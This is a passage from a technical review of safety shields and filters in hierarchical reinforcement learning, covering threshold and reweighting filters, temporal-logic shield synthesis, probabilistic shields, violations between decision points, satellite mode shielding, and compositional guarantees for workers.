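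SQRL blocks every action whose estimated failure probability is over a threshold, and if no action passes, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

A threshold depends on accurate estimates near the cut-off. If the critic overestimates the safety of the near detour as 0.96, the detour passes the 0.95 threshold and the manager's risk rises from 0 to 7.5 per cent. With reweighting, the same error raises the risk only from 7.3 to 7.4 per cent. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports that SQRL mostly identified the right states as safe, but that its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), agents still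 failed with the limit set to 0, the strictest possible, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

Reweighting uses only the relative safety of the options, so if every option had a safety of 0.1, the manager would choose as if there were no shield. A threshold would show that no option was acceptable and that the robot needed a fallback. The version of POS with a neural network can't forbid an option outright either, because the network's output is always above 0. However, Ascari and colleagues raise the output to a fixed power, which makes it easier for the network to represent very small probabilities, such as one in a million.

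Neither filter tracks risk across commands. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) adds a risk budget to the agent's state and uses a learned cost critic to keep the agent safe in expectation. Like CoSHRL's running total, a budget can stop many small risks from adding up.

### Finishing safely and arriving

Completing an option safely is different from reaching a goal safely. If time runs out before the robot arrives, the reach-avoid probability counts the run as a failure, but POS counts it as safe because its recursion assigns a value of 1 wherever the option ends. In the following table, the grid has an additional waiting option, and the robot can continue towards the goal after it enters the hazard.

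| Option | Probability of reaching (4,0) | Probability of completing safely | Probability of reaching (4,0) safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start for 8 moves | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct route | Almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near detour | Almost 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wide detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

POS can use the weaker property because the manager's reward is meant to encourage progress. If the reward is too weak, the agent may stop making progress. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some competing methods kept their costs low by staying in safe regions and never finishing the task.

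An agent learning both to reach a goal and to stay safe will overrate risky routes if it learns only from the relative frequency of the states it reached, because an episode that ends in failure contains no later states. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies this bias in one family of goal-reaching methods and corrects it by accounting for the probability of survival.

An option's initiation set, or start set, can also be based on a learned probability, but this is usually the probability that the option succeeds. In *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues learn a function V(s) that predicts how likely the option is to reach its subgoal from s, and include s in the start set if V(s) exceeds a threshold. They train V by temporal-difference learning, as POS trains its critic. The direct route would pass their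 test at the start of the grid because it nearly always reaches (4,0). Predicted success accounts for safety only when every unsafe event stops the worker from reaching the subgoal, as a fall into a deep pit would.

Bagaria and colleagues describe a problem that also affects safety filters. If a state drops out of the start set early in training, the manager stops trying the option there, so the worker never improves from that state and the set tends to shrink. In their tests on two games, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier became less accurate over time for this reason. They add a bonus for states where the worker is likely to improve, which encourages the manager to try the option there again. In a maze with a four-legged robot, their version of an existing method solved the task quickly, while the original failed.

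A safety threshold can get stuck in the same way, since a wrongly rejected option produces no new data. Retrying an option rejected as unsafe may cause an accident, whereas retrying one rejected as unlikely to succeed only takes time. Reweighting is a compromise, because the manager still occasionally tries doubtful options.

### Results in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in the city simulator from *LogiCity* (2024), where users can set the rules in formal logic. An agent drives across a grid of streets to a fixed goal and earns a reward only on arrival. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route. The manager has four options, each of which takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction. A violation ends the episode.

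The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells and simulates inertia. At each step, the agent has a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose, so it may fail to turn or brake in time.

Ascari and colleagues compared POS with five baselines. Two had no manager and chose single actions, and one of these used the one-step logic shield. The other three chose among the same options as POS, one with no safety term, one with a fixed penalty for violations, and one with an adjustable penalty like the multiplier in ITES. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. POS was tested both with a critic trained in advance and with one that learned online, alongside the manager. The table shows how much each version reduced total violations.

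| Map | Baseline | Reduction with pretrained critic | Reduction with online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety term | Almost total | 87% |
| Large | Options, adjustable penalty | Almost total | 83% |
| Stochastic | Options, adjustable penalty | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic | Options, fixed penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | Single actions, one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

On the Stochastic Map, all the methods learned to reach the goal almost optimally, so POS didn't reduce violations by standing still. POS differs from the one-step shield in two ways, since it uses options and assesses safety over more than one step. Options alone don't seem to explain why POS had fewer violations, because the two baselines that combined options with penalties had slightly more than the one-step shield.

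A low violation count can be misleading. On the Large Map, the remaining baselines, including the one-step shield, had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. In the tuning runs, the agent with a fixed penalty earned no reward at any of the six penalty sizes that Ascari and colleagues tried.

In those tuning runs, the adjustable penalty led to about 770 violations on the Large Map and 77 on the Stochastic Map. If the main runs were similar, there were still roughly 130 violations with the online critic on the Large Map and 15 on the Stochastic Map, which is a lot for a physical vehicle. The pretrained critic had almost none during the main run, but it had already learned from earlier driving, which presumably included violations.

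The method takes little compute. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the Large Map took 104 seconds with a pretrained neural critic and 156 seconds with an online one, compared with 182 seconds for the one-step shield.

### Conditions behind the estimates

The experiments are a fair test of whether a filter can reject a safe destination when the route to it is unsafe, because an intersection may be safe while the street leading to it is full of pedestrians. But the workers are very simple. On the Large Map, each option follows a fixed street with no inertia, so its probability of completing safely is either 0 or 1. Only the Stochastic Map requires the critic to estimate probabilities between 0 and 1.

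Ascari and colleagues judge the critic's accuracy from colour maps, which show low safety in the streets where it should be low. They don't compare the estimates with how often each option failed. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that a safety critic should match the true probability of staying safe, because an uncalibrated score makes it hard to balance performance against safety. A simple check for POS would be to run each option a few hundred times from each intersection and count the violations.

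On the Stochastic Map, the critic's input includes the agent's position and whether it is school time, but also leaves out the previous move, which inertia may repeat. The critic therefore gives the same estimate for an agent that reaches an intersection driving towards the pedestrians as for one that arrives from the side, although the first is in more danger. The subgoal that left out speed had the same problem. The omission also weakens the claim that the critic can learn from any manager's data, because the mix of previous moves depends on which options the manager tends to choose.

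The options are given in advance and stay fixed, like CoSHRL's worker, so the estimates don't go out of date. An online critic can still forget earlier failures, because the manager's recent experience contains fewer of them as it gets safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) deals with this by storing unsafe experiences separately and continuing to train on them.

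Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors free of noise. Under one rule, stopping is always safe, which may not hold if a moving vehicle can hit a stationary one. Sensor noise would matter more for options than for single actions, because the errors compound over an option's steps. If a sensor always reports at least a 1 per cent chance of a pedestrian in the next cell, a harmless option of 20 steps gets a safety of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, while one of 5 steps gets 0.95. The shield would therefore favour short options even when long ones were just as safe.

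## Temporal-logic shields on modes and options

POS and most of the other filters only keep the worker out of an unsafe set. Some safety rules depend instead on the order or timing of events. For example, an agent may have to wait a few seconds after a valve closes before opening it again. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. An algorithm can compute a shield from a rule in this language and a model of the environment.

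Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one time step per second, the rule for closing is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

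G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the formula requires that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps. The logic also has F, "at some step from now on", and U, "until". A formula is true or false of a whole trace, the sequence of observations with one for each time step.

The valve rule is a safety property, which means that any trace that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still do so. Könighofer and colleagues point out that "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is one, so a designer can also express a reach-avoid requirement as a safety property by giving it a time limit.

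### From a formula to a shield

Shield synthesis starts by converting the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. Its current state stores the part of the history that the rule depends on. Six states are enough to track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one step, two steps, or three or more. If the valve moves too early, the automaton enters a seventh state, the error state, and stays there.

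The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment. For the tank, the model needs only ranges for the flow rates. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when it is closed. The model leaves out the heater, which doesn't affect the safety rules.

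The algorithm then forms the product of the automaton and the model. Each product state pairs an automaton state with a model state, such as "closed for one second, 40 litres". The tank's product has 602 states.

The algorithm solves a game on this product. The agent picks the valve setting, and the environment picks any flow within the ranges. The agent loses if the valve moves too early or the tank runs dry or fills up. The algorithm works backwards from these losing states, as for a backward reachable set, but here it adds a state to the set if, for every valve setting, some flow leads to a state already in the set. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe whatever flow the environment picks.

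In each winning state, the shield allows a valve setting only if every possible flow leads to another winning state. It blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres. It allows closing the valve only at 4 litres or more, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. A filter that checked only the next second would miss both dangers.

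Every winning state has at least one allowed choice that leads to another winning state, so the shield never runs out of choices. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking a choice only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The guarantee no longer holds if the real tank departs from the model, for example if 3 litres flow in per second. Any such departure is a win for the agent in the game, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

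On the grid, the environment can turn any move from an exposed cell into a slip, so all three exposed cells are losing states. A shield that models every move therefore blocks the direct route and the near detour but allows the wide detour.

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the agent a menu of safe choices beforehand, and post-posed if it replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A post-posed shield also works with a trained agent that has no input for a menu. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking instead of a single choice, so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. If the grid's manager ranks the three routes from shortest to longest, the shield picks the longest because the other two are unsafe. During training, the agent can receive either a penalty for the unsafe choice or the reward that the substitute earned. Neither guarantees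 that the agent will stop proposing unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Shields that allow a small risk

The game gives an unlikely outcome the same weight as a likely one. Even if only one in a million moves from an exposed cell slipped, the shield would still block the near detour. A probabilistic shield uses a model with transition probabilities and allows choices whose risk is below a threshold.

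Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state, risk(s, h), as the lowest probability of breaking the rule within h steps that any policy can achieve from s. The risk of choosing a is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) risk(s′, h − 1).

The shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. Rieder and colleagues call a state dangerous if every choice in it has a risk above ε, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In such a state, their shield falls back on the choice with the lowest risk.

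Without the time limit h, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as the game, because a small risk that recurs forever eventually makes a violation nearly certain.

This definition uses a best-route value for everything after the current choice, so the shield allows a risky choice as long as safe ones remain available later. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent repeatedly picks between A, which is harmless, and B, which fails with probability 0.1. Even with a limit of 0.1 on the total risk, the shield allows B at every step, and the risks add up as they do on repeated trips along the near detour. A shield could instead count the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

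In a simulated delivery task, a drone had to fly among buildings in gusts of wind with a shield threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. At 0, it learned to fly all the way around a building. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of 0. A low threshold still permits some failures. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents on a slippery grid with lava committed a few violations at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

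### "Always" between decision points

So far, each choice has lasted one time step. A manager's command lasts for many, and designers often keep the model small by using one transition per command. The trace then has one entry per decision point, which changes the meaning of every formula. G means "at every decision point", and a rule that the valve must stay closed for three steps now requires it to stay closed for three commands, however long they last.

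Suppose a spacecraft must keep its battery charge above 20 per cent. The charge is 25 per cent when the spacecraft starts an imaging mode, falls to 18 per cent in the Earth's shadow, and rises to 22 per cent before the mode ends.

```
minute            0     3     7     9     11
charge (%)        25    22    18    20    22
decision point    yes   no    no    no    yes
```

The spacecraft's charge is below the limit for four minutes, but the trace contains only 25 and 22 and so satisfies the formula G(charge > 20). The automaton never reads the 18 and never enters its error state, so even a correctly synthesized shield approves the mode. The same problem arises with the command (4,0) on the grid, which starts and ends in safe cells with a hazard between them.

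Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model. Here the model leaves out most of the elapsed time, and running more simulations to estimate its transition probabilities won't fix that if each one records only where the mode ends.

The omission is less serious when a later check can still detect the violation. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing by choosing every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. The ball moves continuously, but the definition of a safe run covers only the states at decision points. The agent can hit the ball only above a height of 4 metres, so a ball that has almost stopped can't recover, and a later check will find it. A later check would miss a battery violation if the battery had since recharged.

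### Recording what happens during a command

The most direct repair is to record in the model whether a violation occurred during the interval. The designer adds a failure state that the system can never leave. For each starting state q and command a, the transition probabilities become

P(fail | q, a) = share of simulated runs in which the charge drops to 20 per cent or below at any time,

P(q′ | q, a) = share of runs that end in q′ without doing so.

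Suppose the designer simulates the imaging mode 1,000 times from a charge of 25 per cent. Every run ends above 20 per cent, but 300 runs fall below that level in shadow. The original model assigns the command a risk of 0, while the repaired model assigns it at least 0.3, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 now blocks it. The 0.3 estimates the probability of becoming unsafe during the mode, a counterpart to the completion probability that Ascari and colleagues learn from experience.

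A single failure state isn't enough for rules about order or timing. Two commands might both end with the water tank's valve closed, but one closed it a second ago and the other ten seconds ago. The agent may open the valve immediately only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to run the automaton on every step inside the command and record the state it ends in.

The designer can also keep the original model and add a margin to the limit. If the spacecraft's charge changes by at most 1 percentage point per minute, then during an 11-minute mode it can dip at most 5.5 points below the lower of its starting and final values. Requiring more than 25.5 per cent at every decision point therefore keeps it above 20 per cent throughout. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) similarly proves that if a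 controller can satisfy a formula at the sampled moments under suitably modified labels for the states, it can satisfy the original formula in continuous time. However, the margin grows with the length of the command, and a spacecraft at 25 per cent would fail the stricter check even in full sunlight.

Another approach is to constrain the worker between checks. In an example from *Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Function* (2019), a system can change its controls only every 0.2 seconds, but a safety requirement applies from 0.63 to 0.8 seconds, starting between two updates. A planner that checks safety only at the updates can violate this requirement, so the method adds a constraint that holds continuously.

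If the steps inside a command are simple enough, the model can include all of them. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) shield an agent that chooses a task at each junction, such as travelling down a corridor, and can't choose again until the task ends. The model moves this agent and the other agents around it one position at a time, so a collision halfway down a corridor counts as a violation. While the agent carries out one task, the shield computes the risks of the tasks available at the next junction.

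They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, looking 15 steps ahead. The shielded agent never lost through a collision and won about 96 per cent of its games after training, compared with 54 per cent for an unshielded agent. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, whereas computing a shield for every state of a similar game in advance had taken about six hours. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a factory robot that spends minutes on each task could have time to look close to 30 steps ahead.

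Their shield uses a relative threshold. It allows a task if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest task, where δ is between 0 and 1. At least one task always passes, which a fixed threshold can't ensure. But a relative threshold doesn't limit absolute risk. If the safest task fails half the time, δ = 0.5 allows every task. On the grid, where the wide detour has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks the near detour.

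The snake cannot choose its path within a corridor, since the task specifies every position along it. If a learned worker chose its own route, the model would also have to include the worker's policy.

### A spacecraft with four modes

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) applies probabilistic shields to a simulated satellite that photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes, a neural network chooses one of four modes: charging, momentum dumping, imaging mode A or imaging mode B. The satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down internal reaction wheels, and momentum dumping reduces their built-up speed. The network acts as the manager, but fixed control software carries out the modes instead of a learned worker.

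The charge must not fall below 20 per cent, and the wheels must not exceed 80 per cent of their maximum speed. If p₁ means that the charge is too low and p₂ means that the wheel speed is too high, the safety formula is G(¬(p₁ ∨ p₂)), which requires that neither condition hold at any step.

A full description of the satellite could need thousands of variables, but Reed and colleagues used only three in the safety model: turning rate, wheel speed and charge. They divided the ranges of these variables into 100 states. To estimate the transition probabilities, they ran a physics simulator 10,000 times from each state under each mode, with random values for everything else, such as orientation, for a total of 4 million runs.

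Each probability is an average over all satellites in the same state. If one state covers charges from 20 to 40 per cent, a satellite at 21 per cent gets the same risk estimate as one at 39 per cent. The model also leaves out orientation, although a satellite whose solar panels face away from the sun is in more danger.

Reed and colleagues combined this model with the automaton for the safety formula. The original game-based method never found a safe action, so they built three probabilistic shields, all with a threshold of 0.05:

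- The one-step shield allows a mode if the probability of a violation at the next decision point is below 0.05. It may let the satellite enter a state with no safe choices.
- The two-step shield also treats states with no safe choices as unsafe, and repeats this until no more states qualify.
- The Q-optimal shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation over a longer period, and allows a mode if this probability stays below 0.05 after it. This is close to the definition of Rieder and colleagues.

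If no mode passes, the first two shields pick the mode most likely to return the satellite to a safe state, and the third follows the safest policy it has computed.

The two-step shield applies its risk limit of 0.05 to each choice separately, so the permitted risk over the 90 choices in a test run could reach 99 per cent.

In the main test, the satellite had to take five acceptable images within three orbits, alternating between the two imaging modes. The table shows results for agents trained on both the imaging task and the safety formula. Each row covers 1,000 simulated missions, and the last column gives the average number of corrections in missions that completed the task.

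| Shield | Present during training | Task completed | Safety rule violated | Corrections per 90 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% | 11.7% | – |
| One-step | No | 85.9% | 0.6% | 3.7 |
| One-step | Yes | 74.9% | 0.6% | 48.6 |
| Two-step | No | 86.2% | 0.9% | 3.9 |
| Two-step | Yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 47.1 |
| Q-optimal | No | 85.2% | 0.4% | 3.8 |
| Q-optimal | Yes | 73.4% | 0.2% | 49.1 |

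All three shields nearly eliminated the violations but moderately reduced the number of completed tasks. When added after training, they allowed between 4 and 9 violations in 1,000 missions, too few to rank them. Reed and colleagues suspect that the safety model overstates the risks so much that the three designs make similar choices.

A shield works better with an agent that has already learned to avoid most of the danger. Without a shield, an agent trained only on the imaging task violated the safety rule in 55.3 per cent of missions and lost the satellite in 10.9 per cent. Adding a shield reduced violations to at most 0.6 per cent and losses to zero. But the shield had to make 13 to 14 corrections in successful missions and about 29 in unsuccessful ones, and the agent completed the task in about 80 per cent of missions, down from 92.7 per cent.

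Reed and colleagues found that training with the shield in place made their agents worse, contrary to the result in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. The type of shield may explain the difference. In that earlier result, the shield gave the agents a set of safe choices during training, so they learned to choose among them. Reed and colleagues' shield corrected unsafe choices without penalizing the agents, which came to rely on the corrections. These replaced more than half of the agents' choices.

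### Inside the three minutes

The safety model doesn't record what happens inside a mode. Reed and colleagues define a trajectory as a sequence of states with one mode between each consecutive pair, and they attach the safety labels to those states. A transition gives the probability of ending in a certain region after three minutes. If the charge or wheel speed crosses its limit and returns within that time, the model doesn't record it. All three shields use this model, so none of them accounts for such crossings.

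The reported violation rates probably also miss violations between decision points, because the paper judges whether a mission satisfied the formula from the observations at those points. The true rates could be higher than those in the table. No shielded satellite was lost, which suggests that any missed violations were mild.

A three-minute mode is short compared with a 90-minute orbit, so the charge will rarely dip and recover within one mode. Wheel speed is a greater concern, because a satellite turns towards a target and stops by speeding up a wheel and then slowing it down, so the highest speed comes in the middle of the manoeuvre. A mode could start and end with the wheels at 75 per cent of their maximum speed and exceed 80 per cent in between.

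The repair would need little extra work. In the test missions, the simulator advanced in half-second steps, or 360 steps per mode. If the runs that built the safety model used similar steps, Reed and colleagues could have checked both limits at each step and sent every run that crossed a limit to a failure state, the only state they would have needed to add to the model.

Later that year, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) acknowledged in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* that the earlier guarantees hold for the model estimated from simulations but not necessarily for the real system. Their new model gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The bounds cover errors in the learned dynamics, random disturbances and the differences between satellites in the same state. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds. With a risk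 threshold of 0.05, it now blocks a mode whose estimated risk is 0.03 but whose upper bound is 0.08.

The new satellite model has 51,450 states and one-minute steps, and took 17 hours to build. Reed and Lahijanian required the shield to keep the satellite safe for the next two steps, then simulated 1,000 satellites for ten orbits with modes picked at random. All of them stayed safe with the shield and failed without it. When they required safety at every future step instead, the shield found no safe action in any state. They attribute this to the small number of variables in the model, which includes the wheels' speed but not their direction of spin.

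The bounds correct for errors in the transition probabilities, but the formula still refers only to the satellite's state at the end of each minute, when decisions are made. Shorter steps leave less time for an unrecorded violation between decisions, but they require more decisions and looking more steps ahead to cover the same period.

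## Entry and exit guarantees for workers

A shield like the satellite's needs a model of what happens during each command. A designer can instead require each worker to get from any state in a starting set to some state in an end set, within a time limit and with at least a given probability. The manager then plans with these requirements and needs no information about the workers' neural networks.

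Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, built such a system. They describe a worker by a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a policy π. The worker may start only in I, and it stops when it reaches F or runs out of time. Its requirement is

P(π reaches F within T steps, starting from s) ≥ p for every s in I,

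where p is the required success probability. On the grid, a worker for the wide detour could have I = {(0,0)}, F = {(4,0)}, T = 8 and p = 1.

Another rule lets the manager run workers one after the other. If one worker's exit set overlaps another's entry set, the exit set must lie entirely inside the entry set. The exit set then determines which workers the manager can start next, wherever in that set the last one stopped. Neary and colleagues call workers that satisfy this rule composable.

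This rule would reveal the mistake with the robot on the straight track. Suppose one worker exits at column 3 at any speed, and the next may start there only at speed 1 or less. The exit set overlaps the entry set but isn't contained in it, so the two workers aren't composable until the designer adds a speed limit to the exit. Neary and colleagues set such a limit in a test where workers roll a ball through a labyrinth. The ball reaches an exit only if it is within 0.5 metres of a fixed point and moving at 0.5 metres per second or less. But the rule can't reveal a badly chosen exit for the last command, because no worker starts from that exit.

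### Unsafe states on the way

The requirement contains no unsafe set, so formally it concerns only whether the worker reaches the exit. On the grid, the robot can keep moving after it enters the hazard, so a worker that takes the direct route would have a success probability of almost 1.

In the labyrinth, some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the episode before the worker reaches an exit, so the run counts as a failure. A designer can treat any unsafe set the same way by making every unsafe state a dead end. The probability of reaching the exit then equals the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability of reaching the exit without entering an unsafe state. Without this step, the guarantee is still valid, but it covers only reaching the exit, even if the worker passes through unsafe states on the way.

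A run also counts as a failure if the worker avoids the lava but runs out of time. A 5 per cent limit on failures therefore keeps the risk of touching lava to at most 5 per cent, and the real risk may be much lower. But when a worker runs out of time, the manager stops too, and the framework has no fallback for a robot stranded between an entry and an exit.

### A bound on the whole task

The manager plans in a small model that groups together entry states from which the same workers can start. Each command leads to the next group with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. Neary and colleagues prove that

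P(reaching the goal in the real environment) ≥ P(reaching the goal in the small model).

For a fixed sequence of m commands, the right-hand side is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m. The proof takes the commands one at a time. When a worker finishes, the robot is somewhere in the next worker's entry set, but the probability of each state is unknown. The next worker succeeds with probability at least p from every state in the set, so the same bound holds whatever those probabilities are. Multiplying the bounds for all m commands gives a bound for the whole plan.

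The designer sets a target success rate for the whole task, such as 0.95. An optimiser then looks for a plan that meets this target with the smallest sum of required success rates for the workers. The workers train, and test runs measure how often each succeeds. If a worker still falls short after using up its training budget, the optimiser treats its measured success rate as the best that worker can do and looks for another plan.

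### Results in the labyrinth

In the main test, an agent had to cross a labyrinth of rooms with a success probability of at least 0.95. Twelve workers were available, and each action had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. The first plan used four workers to go straight down through the lava rooms. The worker for the top lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps.

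No plan that relied on this worker could meet the target, so the optimiser switched to five other workers that avoided the lava. Each had a requirement of 0.99, and 0.99⁵ is just over 0.95. All five met their requirements, and the complete system passed the target. During training, the small model's predicted success rate closely matched the measured rate for the whole task.

Neary and colleagues attribute the 0.88 to the random slips and claim that no amount of training would have been enough. But in another experiment, a worker that received only images of its surroundings reached 0.94 in the same room, so 0.88 was probably not the best possible rate. Even with 0.94 in that room, the model predicted only 0.91 for the whole task, and the optimiser again chose the route around the lava.

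The system needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single agent without a manager needed about 30 million. In the version with the ball, the system with separate workers met the target in 450,000 steps, while the single agent had not met it after 13 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the designer gave their system the entry and exit states in advance.

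Another experiment used six rooms, arranged into four different labyrinths. By the fourth, the system had already trained every worker it needed, so before taking a step there it could predict that it would meet the target. This works because the rooms are exact copies; the old success rates would no longer apply in a room with a different layout.

### A small model of each worker

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) starts from a map of rooms connected by doors. For each exit of each room, a worker learns to reach that exit without entering an unsafe state.

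The worker's neural network is too large for the planning algorithm to analyse, so the training method also learns a small model of the room. A function φ maps each real state to one of finitely many abstract states, and the model gives the transition probabilities between them. The worker chooses actions from the abstract state alone, so the same policy can run in both the room and the model.

Delgrange and colleagues measure the model's error by comparing its predicted probabilities for the next abstract state with the true ones. The distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The loss L is the average distance over the states the worker visits.

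A worker's value is its discounted probability of success, in which a success after i steps counts as γⁱ. Let V be this value in the real room and V̄ the value in the model. Then

|V − V̄| ≤ L / (ξ(1 − γ)),

where ξ is the fraction of steps on which the episode restarts, so 1/ξ is the average length of an episode. In words, a worker that does well in the model does almost as well in the room, provided that the model is accurate in the states the worker visits. The required accuracy is very high. With episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, L has to be below 0.00001 to keep the gap under 0.1. Delgrange and colleagues estimate L from sampled steps, so the bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. It applies to the average over starting states and allows larger errors from some of them.

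The manager plans on the map. Its state consists of the current room and the door the robot entered by, and its command is the door to leave by. The model gives each command a success probability equal to the worker's value, averaged over the states in which the robot may arrive through the entry door. The remaining probability leads to a sink state, which the robot can never leave. Discounted values can still be multiplied across rooms, because i steps in one room and j steps in another give γⁱ × γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ.

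### Predicted and observed success

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on a grid of rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, where adversaries patrol and sometimes chase the agent. The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, and fails when it has none left. The researchers used four workers, one for each direction, across all the rooms. The table shows averages over repeated runs with γ = 0.99.

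| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted discounted success | Observed discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

The hierarchy solved a task that a single, ordinary deep learning agent could not. In nine rooms, the single agent learned to avoid some of the adversaries but did not learn to reach the goal. The workers were also useful in 25 rooms, although they had trained for only nine.

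The predicted value is almost twice the observed one in the first row, 22 to 43 times as high in the next three, and about 760 times as high in the last, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the two sets of values as close. At the least, the model greatly overestimated how quickly runs would finish. In the second row, successful runs must have averaged more than 400 steps to give a discounted value as low as 0.010, whereas a prediction of 0.434 requires some runs to finish within 83 steps. The percentages can't be used to defend the predictions, because the planner predicted only discounted values.

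The error bound is also too loose to be useful here. The estimated losses for the four workers range from 0.48 to 0.78. Even if episodes lasted a single step, the bound would allow a gap of 48 between two values that both lie between 0 and 1. The true losses may be smaller, because the estimate also counts randomness as error. The estimate equals 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to the state that came next, so even a perfect model of a fair coin would have an estimated loss of 0.5.

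Meeting an adversary always counts as a failure in the first row, but in the other rows the agent can meet one and still succeed. These figures are from the first version of the work, later revised and published as *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*.

### When the safe exit depends on the entrance

Delgrange and colleagues also give an example in which the same command can be right or wrong depending on how the robot entered the room. A central room u has doors to four neighbouring rooms, v₁ to v₄. The goal is v₃, and u contains an unsafe state. The right command depends on where the robot starts in u, which depends on the door it came through.

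| Robot enters u from | Command that works |
|---|---|
| v₁ | Leave for v₄ |
| v₄ | Leave for v₂ |
| v₂ | Leave for v₃ |

A robot that arrives from v₁ therefore has to pass through u three times, going to v₄ and then v₂ before it can take the door to the goal. Whether the command "leave for v₃" is safe depends on the worker's starting state, so a filter has to judge the two together.

If the manager observes only the robot's current room, it cannot distinguish the three situations, and any fixed choice fails, so it must also store the previous room. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this much memory is sometimes necessary and always sufficient in their model, where the door alone determines the probability of each starting state. If the robot's speed on arrival also affected these probabilities, the manager would need that information too. In the framework of Neary and colleagues, a designer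 can avoid this memory requirement by giving each door its own entry set.

### The average and the worst entry state

An entry set can contain both safe and unsafe starting states. Suppose a worker on the grid walks straight along its row to column 4 and may start anywhere in column 0, and the hazard is a dead end. The worker's success probability is 0 from (0,0), 0.9 from (0,1) and 1 from (0,2). The average over these three states is 0.63, but if the previous worker always stops at (0,0), every run fails. Composability allows this because it ensures only that the previous worker stops somewhere in the entry set.

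The theorem of Neary and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires the success probability to hold from every entry state. In their experiments, they don't check this requirement but run each worker 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and use the average, which they say gives "only rough estimates" of the worst case. If a worker with 20 entry states always fails from one of them and always succeeds from the others, its average is 0.95 but its worst case is 0. In the labyrinth, predicted and measured success matched closely, which suggests that using averages caused little error.

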